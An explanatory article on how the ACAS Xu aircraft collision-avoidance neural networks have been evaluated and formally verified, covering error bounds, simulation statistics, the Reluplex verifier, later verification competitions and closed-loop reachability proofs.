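The largest error must be greater than the root mean squared error, unless all the errors are the same size. Of the 600 million scores, 1.6 million could be wrong by 18 points each without raising the root mean squared error above 0.923, if the rest were exact. The penalty on COC that Julian and colleagues later removed from the training data gives a lower limit on the largest error. Where the penalty makes the score jump by about 15 points, the network must be wrong by about 7.5 points on at least one side of the jump. With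 that error, the bound for 60 decisions is 900 points.

Suppose that an NMAC carries a penalty of 100 points, as in the invented example, and that designers would accept a loss equal to one additional NMAC per 100,000 encounters, or 0.001 points per encounter. For the bound to guarantee this over 60 decisions, the network's largest error would have to stay below 0.001 / 120, or about 0.000008. Its average error is about 100,000 times that limit.

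Even such a network could cause more collisions than this, because the score penalises both collisions and manoeuvres. If a weak turn loses 2 points, avoiding 50 weak turns makes up for one NMAC. Singh and Yee similarly warn that a program can lose little total reward without coming close to succeeding at its task. In their example, a program that never reaches its goal can score almost as well as one that does, if the discount makes the distant goal count for little.

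Singh and Yee also point out that users normally can't calculate $\varepsilon$, because they don't know the correct scores. But engineers who compress a table know the target score at every grid point, so they can find the largest error as easily as the average.

They could also use the sum of score differences instead of the bound. In a simulated flight under the network's control, the computer would look up the table's scores each second and record how much worse the network's choice scored. The total leaves out states that no aircraft reaches and weights each disagreement by the difference in score. It also requires fewer encounters than counting NMACs, because NMACs are rare and every disagreement adds to the total. The result would still be approximate, because the equation assumes that the table's scores are correct for the simulated aircraft. Downsampling, sensor noise and the corrections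 the computer makes in flight all weaken that assumption.

### Do mistakes lead to more mistakes?

A different line of research starts from the share of wrong actions instead of the score error. In imitation learning, a program learns a task from recordings of an expert, such as a skilled driver. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the program's mistakes can compound. The recordings contain only situations the expert got into. After one mistake, the program may be in a situation the expert would have avoided. It then has no example of the right action to learn from, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

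*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short version of the calculation. Let $\epsilon$ now be the chance of a wrong action in a state that the expert would visit, let each step cost at most 1, and assume that everything goes wrong after the first mistake. A mistake at the first step spoils all $T$ steps, a first mistake at the second step spoils $T-1$, and so on:

$$T\epsilon + (T-1)\,\epsilon(1-\epsilon) + \dots + \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{T-1} \;\le\; T^2\epsilon$$

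With 60 decisions and a 2% chance of a mistake each time, the sum is about 26, so on average 26 of the 60 seconds would come at or after the first mistake. The simpler bound $T^2\epsilon$ gives 72, which is more than the maximum possible total of 60. Ross and colleagues note that some tasks do show this quadratic growth.

A network trained on a full table is better placed to recover from a mistake, because it has trained on the right answer for every grid state, including the states that follow a mistake. If it wrongly advises COC for a second, its training covers the next state just as it covers any other, and it can advise the turn then. There is therefore no basis for assuming that everything goes wrong after the first mistake.

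Imitation learning has to create this situation artificially. Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, in which the program acts, the expert supplies the right action for every state the program reached, and the program trains on these answers as well. They proved that the additional cost is then at most $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the share of mistakes in the states that the program itself reaches, and $u$ is the most that one mistake can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover from a mistake, $u$ stays small, and the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps $T$ instead of its square.

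In collision avoidance, the effect of a mistake depends on the distance to the intruder. When the intruder is far away, a weak turn that starts one second late leaves the aircraft 1.5 degrees behind its intended heading, which it can easily make up. At close range there may be no time left to recover. Since $u$ is set by the worst state, it can be as high as one NMAC. With 60 decisions and a 2% mistake rate, the bound is then 1.2 NMACs per encounter. The table's actual rate in simulation is about 0.00015.

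The 2% is also the wrong kind of average for this formula, which needs the share of mistakes among the states that aircraft reach when they follow the network. Julian and colleagues measured it over grid points, each counted once, so the share the formula needs could be higher or lower. Mistakes also tend to come in runs, because an aircraft's state changes only a little from one second to the next. Boniol and colleagues write that networks typically fail in localized regions of the state space. An aircraft that enters such a region may get the wrong advisory several times before it leaves. Each wrong advisory then becomes the "previous advisory" of the next state, which determines which of the 45 networks the computer runs.

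More recently, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that a program can imitate an expert without having the expert at hand and still avoid quadratic growth in performance loss. This holds if the program is trained with a logarithmic loss function and uses the same rule at every step, and if the expert always acts the same way in the same state. The performance loss then grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, and doesn't grow at all if the total penalty for an episode has a fixed limit. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the performance loss.

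This result may not apply to a network that compresses a collision avoidance table, even though an encounter in which only a near mid-air collision (NMAC) counts has such a fixed limit. The proof assumes that one of the rules the program could learn matches the expert exactly, so more recordings bring the program ever closer to the expert. A network that compresses a table already has all the data, and its remaining errors come largely from its small size, so more data can't remove them.

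### How averages hide errors

An overall agreement figure mixes states where the right answer is easy with states where it is hard. Boniol and colleagues kept the two apart when they checked five of the published networks, one for each previous advisory. They don't report an overall figure, so the last column below assumes that 5% of the states call for a turn:

| Network | Agreement where the table gives COC | Agreement where the table gives a turn | Overall, if 5% are turns |
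|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.8% | 57.4% | 95.7% |
| 2 | 96.6% | 70.0% | 95.2% |
| 3 | 92.3% | 68.5% | 91.1% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 59.6% | 96.6% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 59.9% | 96.3% |

Network 4's overall agreement with the table is 0.95 × 98.54 + 0.05 × 59.58 = 96.6%. This is the highest of the five networks, but network 4 gives a different advisory from the table in about four out of ten states that call for a turn. Network 3 has the lowest overall agreement and the second-highest agreement on turns. Choosing between these networks by overall agreement would therefore tend to favor one that is worse at avoiding collisions.

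A program that always answers COC would never avoid a collision, but it would reach 95% under the same assumption, about the same as network 2 and more than network 3.

Overall agreement also depends on the grid. If the designers doubled the number of grid points in the COC region, for example by adding distant intruders, the share of grid points with turn advisories would fall from 5% to 2.6%. Network 4's overall agreement would rise to 97.5% without any change in the network.

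The networks may have learned from a different table, so some of the disagreement on turns may come from differences between two versions of the table. The arithmetic would hide a weakness in the same way whatever its cause.

Splitting the states into two groups doesn't show which advisory replaced which. A strong left turn in place of a weak one, a right turn in place of a left one, and COC in place of any turn all count as disagreements. Julian and colleagues used confusion matrices, which list how often the network gave each of the five advisories for each of the table's advisories. Adding the score difference for each disagreement would distinguish those with small differences from those with large ones.

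### How much a simulation can prove

Simulated encounters measure the loss of performance directly, but even millions of them produce few near midair collisions (NMACs). In the 2018 test with 10 million encounters, the published rates imply 1,472 NMACs with the updated table, 1,846 with the first 45 networks, 1,564 after Julian and colleagues removed the clear-of-conflict penalty from the training data, and 1,451 with the final networks.

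If the encounters are independent and count equally, the number of NMACs varies by chance with a standard deviation of about its square root. For the table, that is √1,472, or about 38. If the two systems fly separate sets of encounters, the standard deviation of the difference between their counts is the square root of the counts' sum. Chance alone rarely produces a difference of more than two standard deviations.

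| Comparison | Difference in NMACs | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 45 networks and table | +374 | 58 | 6.5 |
| Networks without the COC penalty and table | +92 | 55 | 1.7 |
| Final networks and table | −21 | 54 | 0.4 |

The first networks were clearly worse than the table. It is unclear whether the final ones are better or worse, because the counts are compatible with anything from about 9% fewer near mid-air collisions to 6% more. Julian and colleagues would have needed about 270 million encounters to detect a true difference of 1.4% this way.

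The final networks reversed their advice in about 314,000 of the 10 million encounters, compared with about 270,000 for the table, a difference of more than 50 standard deviations. This was the only measure on which the final networks did worse. Because reversals are more frequent than NMACs, their increase is much more certain than the decrease in NMACs.

The earlier result that the single large network had 18% fewer NMACs than the table is less certain than it may seem. In 1.5 million encounters, the rates correspond to about 232 NMACs with the table and 191 with the network. The difference of 41 is only twice its standard deviation of 21. Weighting encounters by their likelihood usually adds uncertainty, because a few heavily weighted encounters can dominate the result. For instance, if 50 encounters made up half of a weighted total of 1,472 NMACs, the total's standard deviation would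 be about 108 instead of 38.

Testing both systems on the same encounters can reduce the uncertainty. Encounters that end the same way with both systems then cancel out, and only those that end differently matter. Julian and colleagues used one set of encounters in 2018, but they don't report how many NMACs the two systems had in common. The same totals could come from very different results, as these three invented cases show:

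| NMAC with both | Only with the table | Only with the networks | Standard deviation of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 472 | 451 | 30 |
| 1,400 | 72 | 51 | 11 |
| 1,440 | 32 | 11 | 7 |

In the last case, the 21 fewer NMACs would be a difference of three standard deviations and probably a real improvement. In the first case, a difference of 21 could easily be due to chance, and the networks would have caused 451 NMACs that the table avoids.

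The table and the networks can therefore have the same number of NMACs, but in different encounters. In the two encounters from 2018 whose flight paths Julian and colleagues compare, the table leads to an NMAC and the network does not. There must also be encounters where only the network leads to an NMAC, unless the networks avoided exactly 21 of the table's NMACs and caused no new ones. If the new NMACs are concentrated in one geometry, such as overtaking a slow intruder, an operator whose aircraft often meet that geometry would be worse off with the networks than with the table, even though the overall rate is the same.

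Checking each geometry separately requires many more encounters. If $n$ independent encounters produce no NMAC, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at the 95% confidence level. Ten thousand encounters of one geometry without an NMAC therefore show only that its rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, which is twice the table's overall rate. Julian and colleagues accept that simulations can't guarantee correct behaviour in every possible state, and suggest using mathematical proofs about the network to cover the states that no simulation reaches.

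## Proving properties of the network on its own

The proofs that Julian and colleagues suggest concern input-output properties. An input-output property is a requirement on the network's output for every input in a given region:

$$N(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

Here $N(x)$ is the list of scores the network calculates for state $x$, $X$ is the region, and $Y$ contains the outputs an engineer would accept. For example, $X$ could contain every state in which an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and approaching fast, and $Y$ every list of scores in which clear of conflict (COC) isn't the best. A proof covers all the states in the region, including the infinitely many between grid points.

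This definition doesn't refer to the table or restrict what the network does outside the region. A network can therefore satisfy every property on a list and still disagree with the table in most states. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved four properties of the published ACAS Xu network used when the previous advisory is COC and no time is left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Boniol and colleagues found that the same network matched only 57% of the turning advisories in what may be a different version of the table. A network that matches the table at every grid point can still violate a property, either between the points or at points where the table violates it too.

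### A proof for a network with two units

Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two ReLU units. The first unit receives $x$ and the second receives $-x$. The output is the lead of COC over a turn, which is the difference between their scores:

$$\text{lead} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - 1.5$$

The property to prove is that the lead is always negative, which means the network never advises COC. Testing many values of $x$ supports this but leaves out the values in between. Interval arithmetic covers all of them at once by calculating the lowest and highest value that each unit can reach.

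| Inputs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Lead of COC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1.5 to 0.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | −1.5 to −0.5 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | −1.5 to −0.5 |

In the first row, the upper bound is 0.5, so COC might win and the proof fails. The bound is too loose because it adds the highest value of unit 1, which occurs at $x = 1$, to the highest value of unit 2, which occurs at $x = -1$, and no single input produces both.

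The remedy is to split the proof into two cases, depending on whether unit 1 is active. If it is active, it passes $x$ on, and $x$ can't be negative, so unit 2 returns zero. If it is inactive, it returns zero, and only unit 2 contributes. The lead is at most −0.5 in both cases, which completes the proof.

One split was enough here because it also determined the state of the other unit. In the worst case, a network with $n$ units requires $2^n$ cases, which is about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A useful verifier has to avoid examining most of the cases.

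### How Reluplex works

Before 2017, specialised tools could only handle networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues developed Reluplex to handle 300. Reluplex searches the region of states that a property covers for a counterexample, which is a state where the network's output is unacceptable. The property holds if the search establishes that there is none.

Everything in this search except the ReLUs is linear: the weighted sums in the network, the limits of the region and the comparisons between scores. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, gives every quantity a trial value, then repairs the values one after another until all the constraints hold or one of them can't be met.

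Reluplex extends this to ReLUs by keeping two values for each unit, one before the ReLU and one after it. The two may contradict each other for a while, and the algorithm repairs them along with everything else. Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with the same two units as above, whose output is simply their sum. (They describe the output as always identical to the input, but that is true only for inputs of zero or more, because the sum is the absolute value of $x$.) The search is for an input between 0 and 1 that gives an output between 0.5 and 1:

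| Step | x | Unit 1, before and after | Unit 2, before and after | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with zeros | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Raise the output to its lower limit | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| Make the units add up to the output | 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| Repair the ReLU of unit 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| Adjust x to match unit 1 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| Adjust unit 2 to match x | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, 0 | 0.5 |

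All the constraints now hold, and the search has found the input 0.5 without splitting on either unit.

In larger networks, Reluplex splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. It then examines the active and inactive cases separately, narrowing the ranges of the other values in each, much as in the interval example. If a unit's input is then always positive or always negative, that unit needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units determined the state of all the others. If the ranges contradict each other, the current case contains no counterexample, and Reluplex returns to an earlier split. If it rules out every case, the property holds.

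Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems, using two of the ACAS Xu networks and a limit of four hours per problem. The best of the five, the optimisation program Gurobi, solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, each in at most 93 seconds.

### The ten ACAS Xu properties

Katz and colleagues then wrote ten properties for the 45 published networks. These networks calculate costs, so the advisory with the lowest number wins.

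| No. | Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the cost of COC is at most 1,500 | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2 | In the same states, COC is never the worst advisory | 36 | proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 | If the intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching, the advisory isn't COC | 42 | proved for all | 7.8 hours |
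| 4 | If the intruder is close, straight ahead and flying the same way more slowly, the advisory isn't COC | 42 | proved for all | 3.5 hours |
| 5 | If the intruder is very close and approaching from the left, the advisory is strong right | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6 | If the intruder is far enough away, the advisory is COC | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | – |
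| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was weak left, the advisory is COC or weak left | 1 | violated | 11 hours |
| 9 | If an intruder is nearby, the advisory is strong left even after weak right | 1 | proved | 28 hours |
| 10 | If the intruder is far away, the advisory is COC | 1 | proved | 5.5 hours |

Property 2 applies to the networks used when the previous advisory was a turn. Properties 3 and 4 apply to all networks except the three used when the previous advisory was COC and the aircraft were at least 60 seconds from losing vertical separation. Katz and colleagues ran 171 checks, each testing one property on one network. They obtained 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples in about ten days of computing, and five checks remained unresolved.

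Nearly all the counterexamples concern property 2, and Katz and colleagues decided afterwards that the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The networks strongly favour the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rank COC last even when the intruder is far away. Here the property poorly described what the designers wanted, so a failed check can mean that either the network or the property needs correcting.

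The counterexample to property 8 showed an error in the network, whose advice differed from the table's. Katz and colleagues, who had already seen the discrepancy in simulations, planned to retrain the network. The search confirmed the fault and supplied an exact state in which it occurs.

They also checked whether small changes to the input could change the advisory. For five arbitrary states of one network, they tried five values of $\delta$, the largest change allowed in any input. Three of the states kept their advisory for every change up to 0.1. The other two kept it up to 0.025 but not up to 0.05. A changed advisory isn't necessarily an error, since every state close to the border between two advisories has neighbours with different advice. The running time grew quickly with $\delta$. The proof for one state took six seconds with $\delta = 0.01$ and four hours with $\delta = 0.1$.

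### Verifiers since Reluplex

Later verifiers calculate tighter bounds, so they need fewer splits. Instead of a fixed highest value for each unit, they use a straight line that depends on the input. In the example with two units, the line from 0 at $x = -1$ to 1 at $x = 1$ lies on or above the output of unit 1 everywhere, and its mirror image does the same for unit 2:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \le \frac{1+x}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) \le \frac{1-x}{2}$$

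Adding the two lines cancels $x$ and gives 1. The lead of COC is thus at most −0.5, which completes the proof without a split. Graphics processors can calculate such bounds for many cases at once. If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits on units or divides the input region into smaller pieces. Dividing the region is practical for ACAS Xu because each network has only five inputs.

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The ACAS Xu part of the competition applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, for a total of 186 questions.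 Each tool has 116 seconds per question.

| Tool | Proved | Violated | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck (each) | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 98.9% |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 98.4% |
| SobolBox | 115 | 42 | 84.4% |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 49.5% |

Three tools settled every question, including those Reluplex had left open. Reluplex took 50 hours to check Property 6 in 2017, while these tools took less than two minutes, though on newer hardware. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built one of the three, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

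The ACAS Xu networks are no longer a hard test for the best verifiers. Nine of the 13 tools answered at least 95% of the questions. The questions aren't trivial, though, since SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and calculates bounds but never splits the problem, answered only half of them. Larger networks remain difficult. The best tool answered 63% of 60 questions about image classifiers, which were selected partly because they are hard. Another set includes ACAS Xu networks that researchers rewrote to make verification harder without changing their outputs.

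Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it. A claimed proof is harder to check, and the competition accepts it unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect or unsupported answer by the tool nnenum on the ACAS Xu questions and three by the tool ACT. They want every tool to eventually supply a proof that a separate program can check. Until then, agreement between three tools that work differently is good evidence, although rounding errors could affect all of them.

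### How little the properties cover

Property 7 spans the whole input space of its network: distances up to 60,760 feet, all directions and headings, an ownship speed of 100 to 1,200 feet per second and an intruder speed of up to 1,200. Dividing the volume of each property's region by the volume of this space gives the share that the property covers:

| Property | Share of the network's input space |
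|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 40 million |
| 4 | zero, because it fixes the intruder's heading exactly |
| 5 | 1 in 180 million |
| 6 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 7 | all of it |
| 8 | 1 in 900 |
| 9 | 1 in 30 million |
| 10 | 1 in 30,000 |

For 40 of the 45 networks, Katz and colleagues checked nothing beyond properties 1 to 4. These properties apply to only 0.02% of the input space, and they are easy to satisfy there. Suppose a network gave weak left a cost of 0, COC a cost of 1 and the other advisories a cost of 2 in every state. The cost of COC would be below 1,500, and COC would be neither the best advisory nor the worst. The network would therefore satisfy all four properties while always advising a weak left turn, even with no other aircraft nearby.

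Many of the states in these regions are far from typical, although a small volume can still contain important states. Properties 1 to 4 concern an ownship flying at 980 feet per second (about 580 knots) or more, which is faster than most airliners cruise. In properties 1 and 2, the minimum is 678 knots, above the 600 knots that the standards for the real systems allow for.

Property 3 also covers states in which it is too late to prevent a collision. The intruder is at most 1,800 feet ahead, and the aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn moves the ownship only about 20 feet to the side in that time. In property 5, the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away, already inside the 500-foot horizontal limit for a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Requiring the right advisory in these states is reasonable, but whether the aircraft stay apart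 depends on what the network advised much earlier.

The shape of the regions is another restriction. Almost all are boxes, which set a separate range for each input, but whether two aircraft are on a collision course depends on how the inputs combine. For example, an intruder on a parallel track in the opposite direction, 0.1 radians to one side of the nose, will pass about 150 feet away if it is now 1,500 feet away, but about 6,000 feet away if it is now 60,000 feet away. A box that includes both distances mixes a near miss with a harmless encounter, so no single advisory suits all of it. Engineers can instead use many small boxes or a weaker requirement. In 2026, the competition introduced a new format that can also express formulas linking several inputs, as well as comparisons between networks.

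Nobody has shown that the ten properties together imply collision avoidance, and the example of the network that always turns left suggests that they don't. Each property concerns a single decision, but whether two aircraft collide depends on many decisions and on how both aircraft move between them. A network that alternated between left and right every second would satisfy property 3 but keep the aircraft on roughly the same course. Katz and colleagues left the question of whether following the networks' advice keeps aircraft apart to future work.

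### Errors that sampling can miss

The best argument for checking such properties is that a proof rules out gross errors throughout the region each property covers. Katz and colleagues point out that a proof leaves no room for irregularities between tested points. A fault the size of property 3's region would occupy one forty-millionth of the input space, so a test of ten million states drawn at random from the whole space would have only a 22% chance of hitting it.

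This advantage is smaller once engineers know which region to examine, because they can then take all their samples there. In the competition, SobolBox spread sample points evenly over the region and searched onward from the most promising ones, without calculating any guaranteed bounds. It found 42 of the 47 violations, so a good search finds most errors of this kind, though not all. It also reported 115 properties as satisfied. None of these reports turned out to be wrong, but its author, Sarthak Das, describes them as high-confidence results without a guarantee.

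For the 139 checks where the property holds, only a proof can rule out an undiscovered counterexample. Proofs are particularly useful after retraining, which can correct an error in one region and create another elsewhere. With current tools, engineers can repeat all 186 checks in at most six hours on one computer to find out whether the retrained networks still satisfy the properties that held before.

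## Whether aircraft stay apart when the network gives the advisories

Closed-loop safety means that no near mid-air collisions (NMACs) occur over time as the network gives an advisory, the aircraft move, and the network gives the next advisory in the new state. A proof therefore needs a model of how the pilot and the intruder behave, as well as the network.

A series of reasonable advisories can end in an NMAC, as an invented encounter shows. The system advises the ownship to descend when it is below the intruder and to climb when it is above. The intruder flies level, and the two aircraft will lose horizontal separation in eight seconds. The ownship climbs or descends at 20 feet per second, and its pilot follows each advisory two seconds late.

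| Second | Ownship's height relative to the intruder | Advisory | Flown during the next second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30 ft | descend | climb |
| 1 | −10 ft | descend | climb |
| 2 | +10 ft | climb | descend |
| 3 | −10 ft | descend | descend |
| 4 | −30 ft | descend | climb |
| 5 | −10 ft | descend | descend |
| 6 | −30 ft | descend | descend |
| 7 | −50 ft | descend | descend |
| 8 | −70 ft | | |

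Every advisory directs the ownship away from the intruder, so the system would satisfy an input-output property that requires this. But the ownship ends up only 70 feet below the intruder, which is a near mid-air collision (NMAC) because the separation is under 100 feet. If the system had kept advising a descent at second 2, the ownship would have been 110 feet below.

### Advisories that leave a way out

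Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, looked for a requirement on single advisories that would make the whole encounter safe. They adapted equations that earlier researchers had used to check the table. An advisory is "safe" in a state if following it for the rest of the encounter avoids an NMAC. For a climb advisory in VCAS, the ownship's height gain after $\tau$ seconds is

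$$h(\tau) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2 + v\tau & \text{until the ownship reaches the advised rate} \\[4pt] v_{\text{adv}}\,\tau - \dfrac{(v_{\text{adv}}-v)^2}{2a} & \text{afterwards} \end{cases}$$

where $v$ is its present climb rate, $v_{\text{adv}}$ the advised rate and $a$ the acceleration.

This condition is too strict, because the system can change its advice every second. Julian and colleagues therefore call an advisory "safeable" if, after the pilot has followed it for one second, either the strongest reversal or the strongest continuation still avoids an NMAC. The next table applies these rules to a level ownship with a level intruder 50 feet above it and an advised rate of 1,500 feet per minute. The figures are the vertical separation when the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

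| Time left | Climb throughout | Climb for 1 second, then reverse | Descend throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 161 ft | 220 ft | 261 ft |
| 6 seconds | 61 ft | 120 ft | 161 ft |
| 4 seconds | 11 ft | 70 ft | 111 ft |

With ten seconds left, a climb is safe. With six seconds left, it is no longer safe but still safeable, because a reversal one second later gives 120 feet of separation. With four seconds left, the climb is neither safe nor safeable, even if strengthened, and the network should advise a descent. If the network gives a safeable advisory whenever one exists, then in an encounter that starts in a safeable state there is always a way to keep the aircraft apart.

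To check this, Julian and colleagues calculated the unsafeable region for each advisory and removed the states in which no advisory is safeable. The borders of these regions are curved, and the verifier Reluplex can handle only straight ones, so they replaced the curves with line segments that slightly enlarge the unsafeable region. They then cut the regions into slices and used Reluplex to determine whether the network gives the unsafeable advisory anywhere in each slice.

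Reluplex solved 42,032 such queries in 11 hours and found 3,957 counterexamples, or 9.4%. In 2,605 of them the network advised clear of conflict (COC). Some of these are plain errors, in which the network advises COC although a collision is imminent. Many other counterexamples lie on the border between climb and descend advisories. In some encounters the unsafeable regions of these two advisories meet at a single point, so the network would have to switch between them at exactly that point. Julian and colleagues concede that no network can do this everywhere, and propose checking only states in which at least two advisories are safeable.

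The check assumes exact measurements and a pilot who responds without delay. The equations include the ownship's vertical speed but not the intruder's, which fits an intruder in level flight. Each counterexample is a state in which the network gives a single bad advisory, and the check doesn't establish whether an encounter could lead to that state.

### Following all encounters forwards

Julian and Kochenderfer started at the beginning of the encounter instead. They divided the VCAS states into 653,600 cells, boxes that each cover a small range of heights, climb rates and times. The calculation has four steps:

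1. Mark every cell in which an encounter can begin, 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation.
2. Use a verifier to find all the advisories that the network gives anywhere in each marked cell.
3. Calculate where each of these advisories can lead within one second, and mark every cell that this region touches.
4. Repeat from the newly marked cells until one of them contains an NMAC or the set of marked cells stops changing.

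At each repetition they also mark the cells with the greatest height difference, because an intruder may arrive late from above or below.

In one cell, for example, the intruder is 200 to 210 feet above the ownship, which is climbing at 0 to 2 feet per second. If the network advises a descent and the pilot accelerates downwards at 12.2 feet per second squared, the intruder will be 204 to 216 feet above one second later. With cells 10 feet high, this range overlaps two of them, and the calculation continues from every state in both, including states that the aircraft can't reach. If the network gives different advisories in two parts of a cell, the calculation allows both throughout the cell. It therefore never misses a possible encounter, but it includes impossible ones. If no marked cell contains an NMAC, the network is safe under the assumptions. If one does, the NMAC may be a real possibility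 or a result of the overestimate.

Julian and Kochenderfer proved their VCAS networks safe in this way. When the aircraft lose horizontal separation, they are at least 390 feet apart vertically. The set of marked cells stops changing 29 seconds later, with no near midair collision (NMAC), so the proof also covers the case where one aircraft stays above the other indefinitely.

The proof assumes exact sensors and an intruder that stays level. The pilot responds at once and accelerates at exactly 12.2 feet per second squared, or 13.4 for a strengthened advisory. After COC the pilot accelerates by no more than 3, although the table's model allows for 10.7. Julian and Kochenderfer then allowed the acceleration to vary:

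| Permitted deviation (ft/s²) | Smallest vertical separation | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 ft | yes |
| 3 | 200 ft | yes |
| 5 | 101 ft | yes |
| 6 | 12 ft | no |

With a pilot who responds up to three seconds late, many NMACs became reachable. As in the invented encounter, the pilot was still following an older advisory when the ownship crossed the intruder's height and the network reversed its advice. Julian and Kochenderfer restored the proof that NMACs are unreachable by adding a rule that prevents a second reversal, without changing the network.

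The horizontal system, HCAS, was harder to verify, requiring 74.1 million cells and 14.8 billion verifier queries, which took 227 processor-hours. Using distances and angles as inputs produced large overestimates, so Julian and Kochenderfer trained new networks that take the intruder's position as two coordinates. They fixed the ownship's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185, and assumed that the intruder flies straight and the ownship turns at exactly the advised rate. Under these assumptions, the aircraft stay at least 1,046 feet apart, about twice the NMAC limit.

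This proof failed when the turn rates deviated slightly. Julian and Kochenderfer then calculated a new table with a lower penalty for alerts and trained new networks on it. With these networks, the proof held for deviations of 0.2 degrees per second by both aircraft, but alerts were more frequent. The table's own model includes intruder turns of up to 1 degree per second, five times that deviation.

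They also tested how late the HCAS networks can start giving advice, since a system that is avoiding one aircraft may have to let another come close. The proof succeeded for intruders outside a circle that extends from 2,000 feet behind the ownship to 11,600 feet ahead. The proof failed when they shrank the circle so that it extended only 10,000 feet ahead.

Two further attempts failed. When the aircraft had equal speeds, the calculation's overestimates allowed the intruder to catch up with the ownship. With position errors of up to 5% of the distance, many cells allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn, so the calculation couldn't rule out the network repeatedly reversing its advice until the aircraft collided. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest penalising reversals more heavily, but they don't report a proof that accounts for sensor error.

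### Tracing collisions backwards

The search can also start from the collisions, as researchers did in 2022 with the 45 published ACAS Xu networks. They covered the full range of speeds, which is 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the ownship and up to 1,200 for the intruder. They assumed perfect sensors, an ownship that follows every advisory instantly and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight.

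Their method rounds the state before each decision, at first to the nearest 500 feet in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. The network then receives only a finite number of different inputs, like a table, and the computer can simply run it on each of them without a verifier. The search has four steps:

1. Divide all the NMAC states into small sets. The first attempt used 1,267,200 sets, each with a particular last advisory.
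2. Undo one second of flight under that advisory to find where the aircraft were before.
3. Run the network on the rounded states in that region, for each possible previous advisory, and keep only the states in which it really gives the advisory in question.
4. Repeat from the remaining states until none are left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system isn't yet active.

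If no states are left, the rounded network can't cause the NMACs in that set. If the search gets beyond 60,760 feet, it has found a complete encounter that ends in an NMAC. Because the search used rounded inputs, the researchers replayed the encounter with the original network. If the NMAC disappeared, they halved the rounding steps and searched again.

### Four encounters that end in an NMAC

The first collisions appeared within a minute, and they also occurred when the original networks received unrounded inputs. The researchers describe four encounters in detail. The last column of this table gives the closest distance $d$ for the published starting states, calculated with the formula introduced with the COC penalty.

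| Encounter | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Length | Closest distance if both had flown straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, crossing | 140 ft/s (83 knots) | 1,113 ft/s (660 knots) | 58 s | 490 ft |
| B, from behind | 114 ft/s (68 knots) | 1,100 ft/s (652 knots) | 61 s | 4,260 ft |
| C, crossing | 964 ft/s (571 knots) | 1,198 ft/s (710 knots) | 75 s | 4,740 ft |
| D, slower intruder | 111 ft/s (66 knots) | 390 ft/s (231 knots) | 159 s | 75 ft |

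In encounter A, the aircraft are on a collision course. The network advises a weak right turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, and it keeps the ownship turning right for 56 seconds. The aircraft still pass only 309 feet apart, because the ownship is too slow to get out of the way. The researchers suggest either extending the range, which would probably require retraining, or adding an advisory not to turn.

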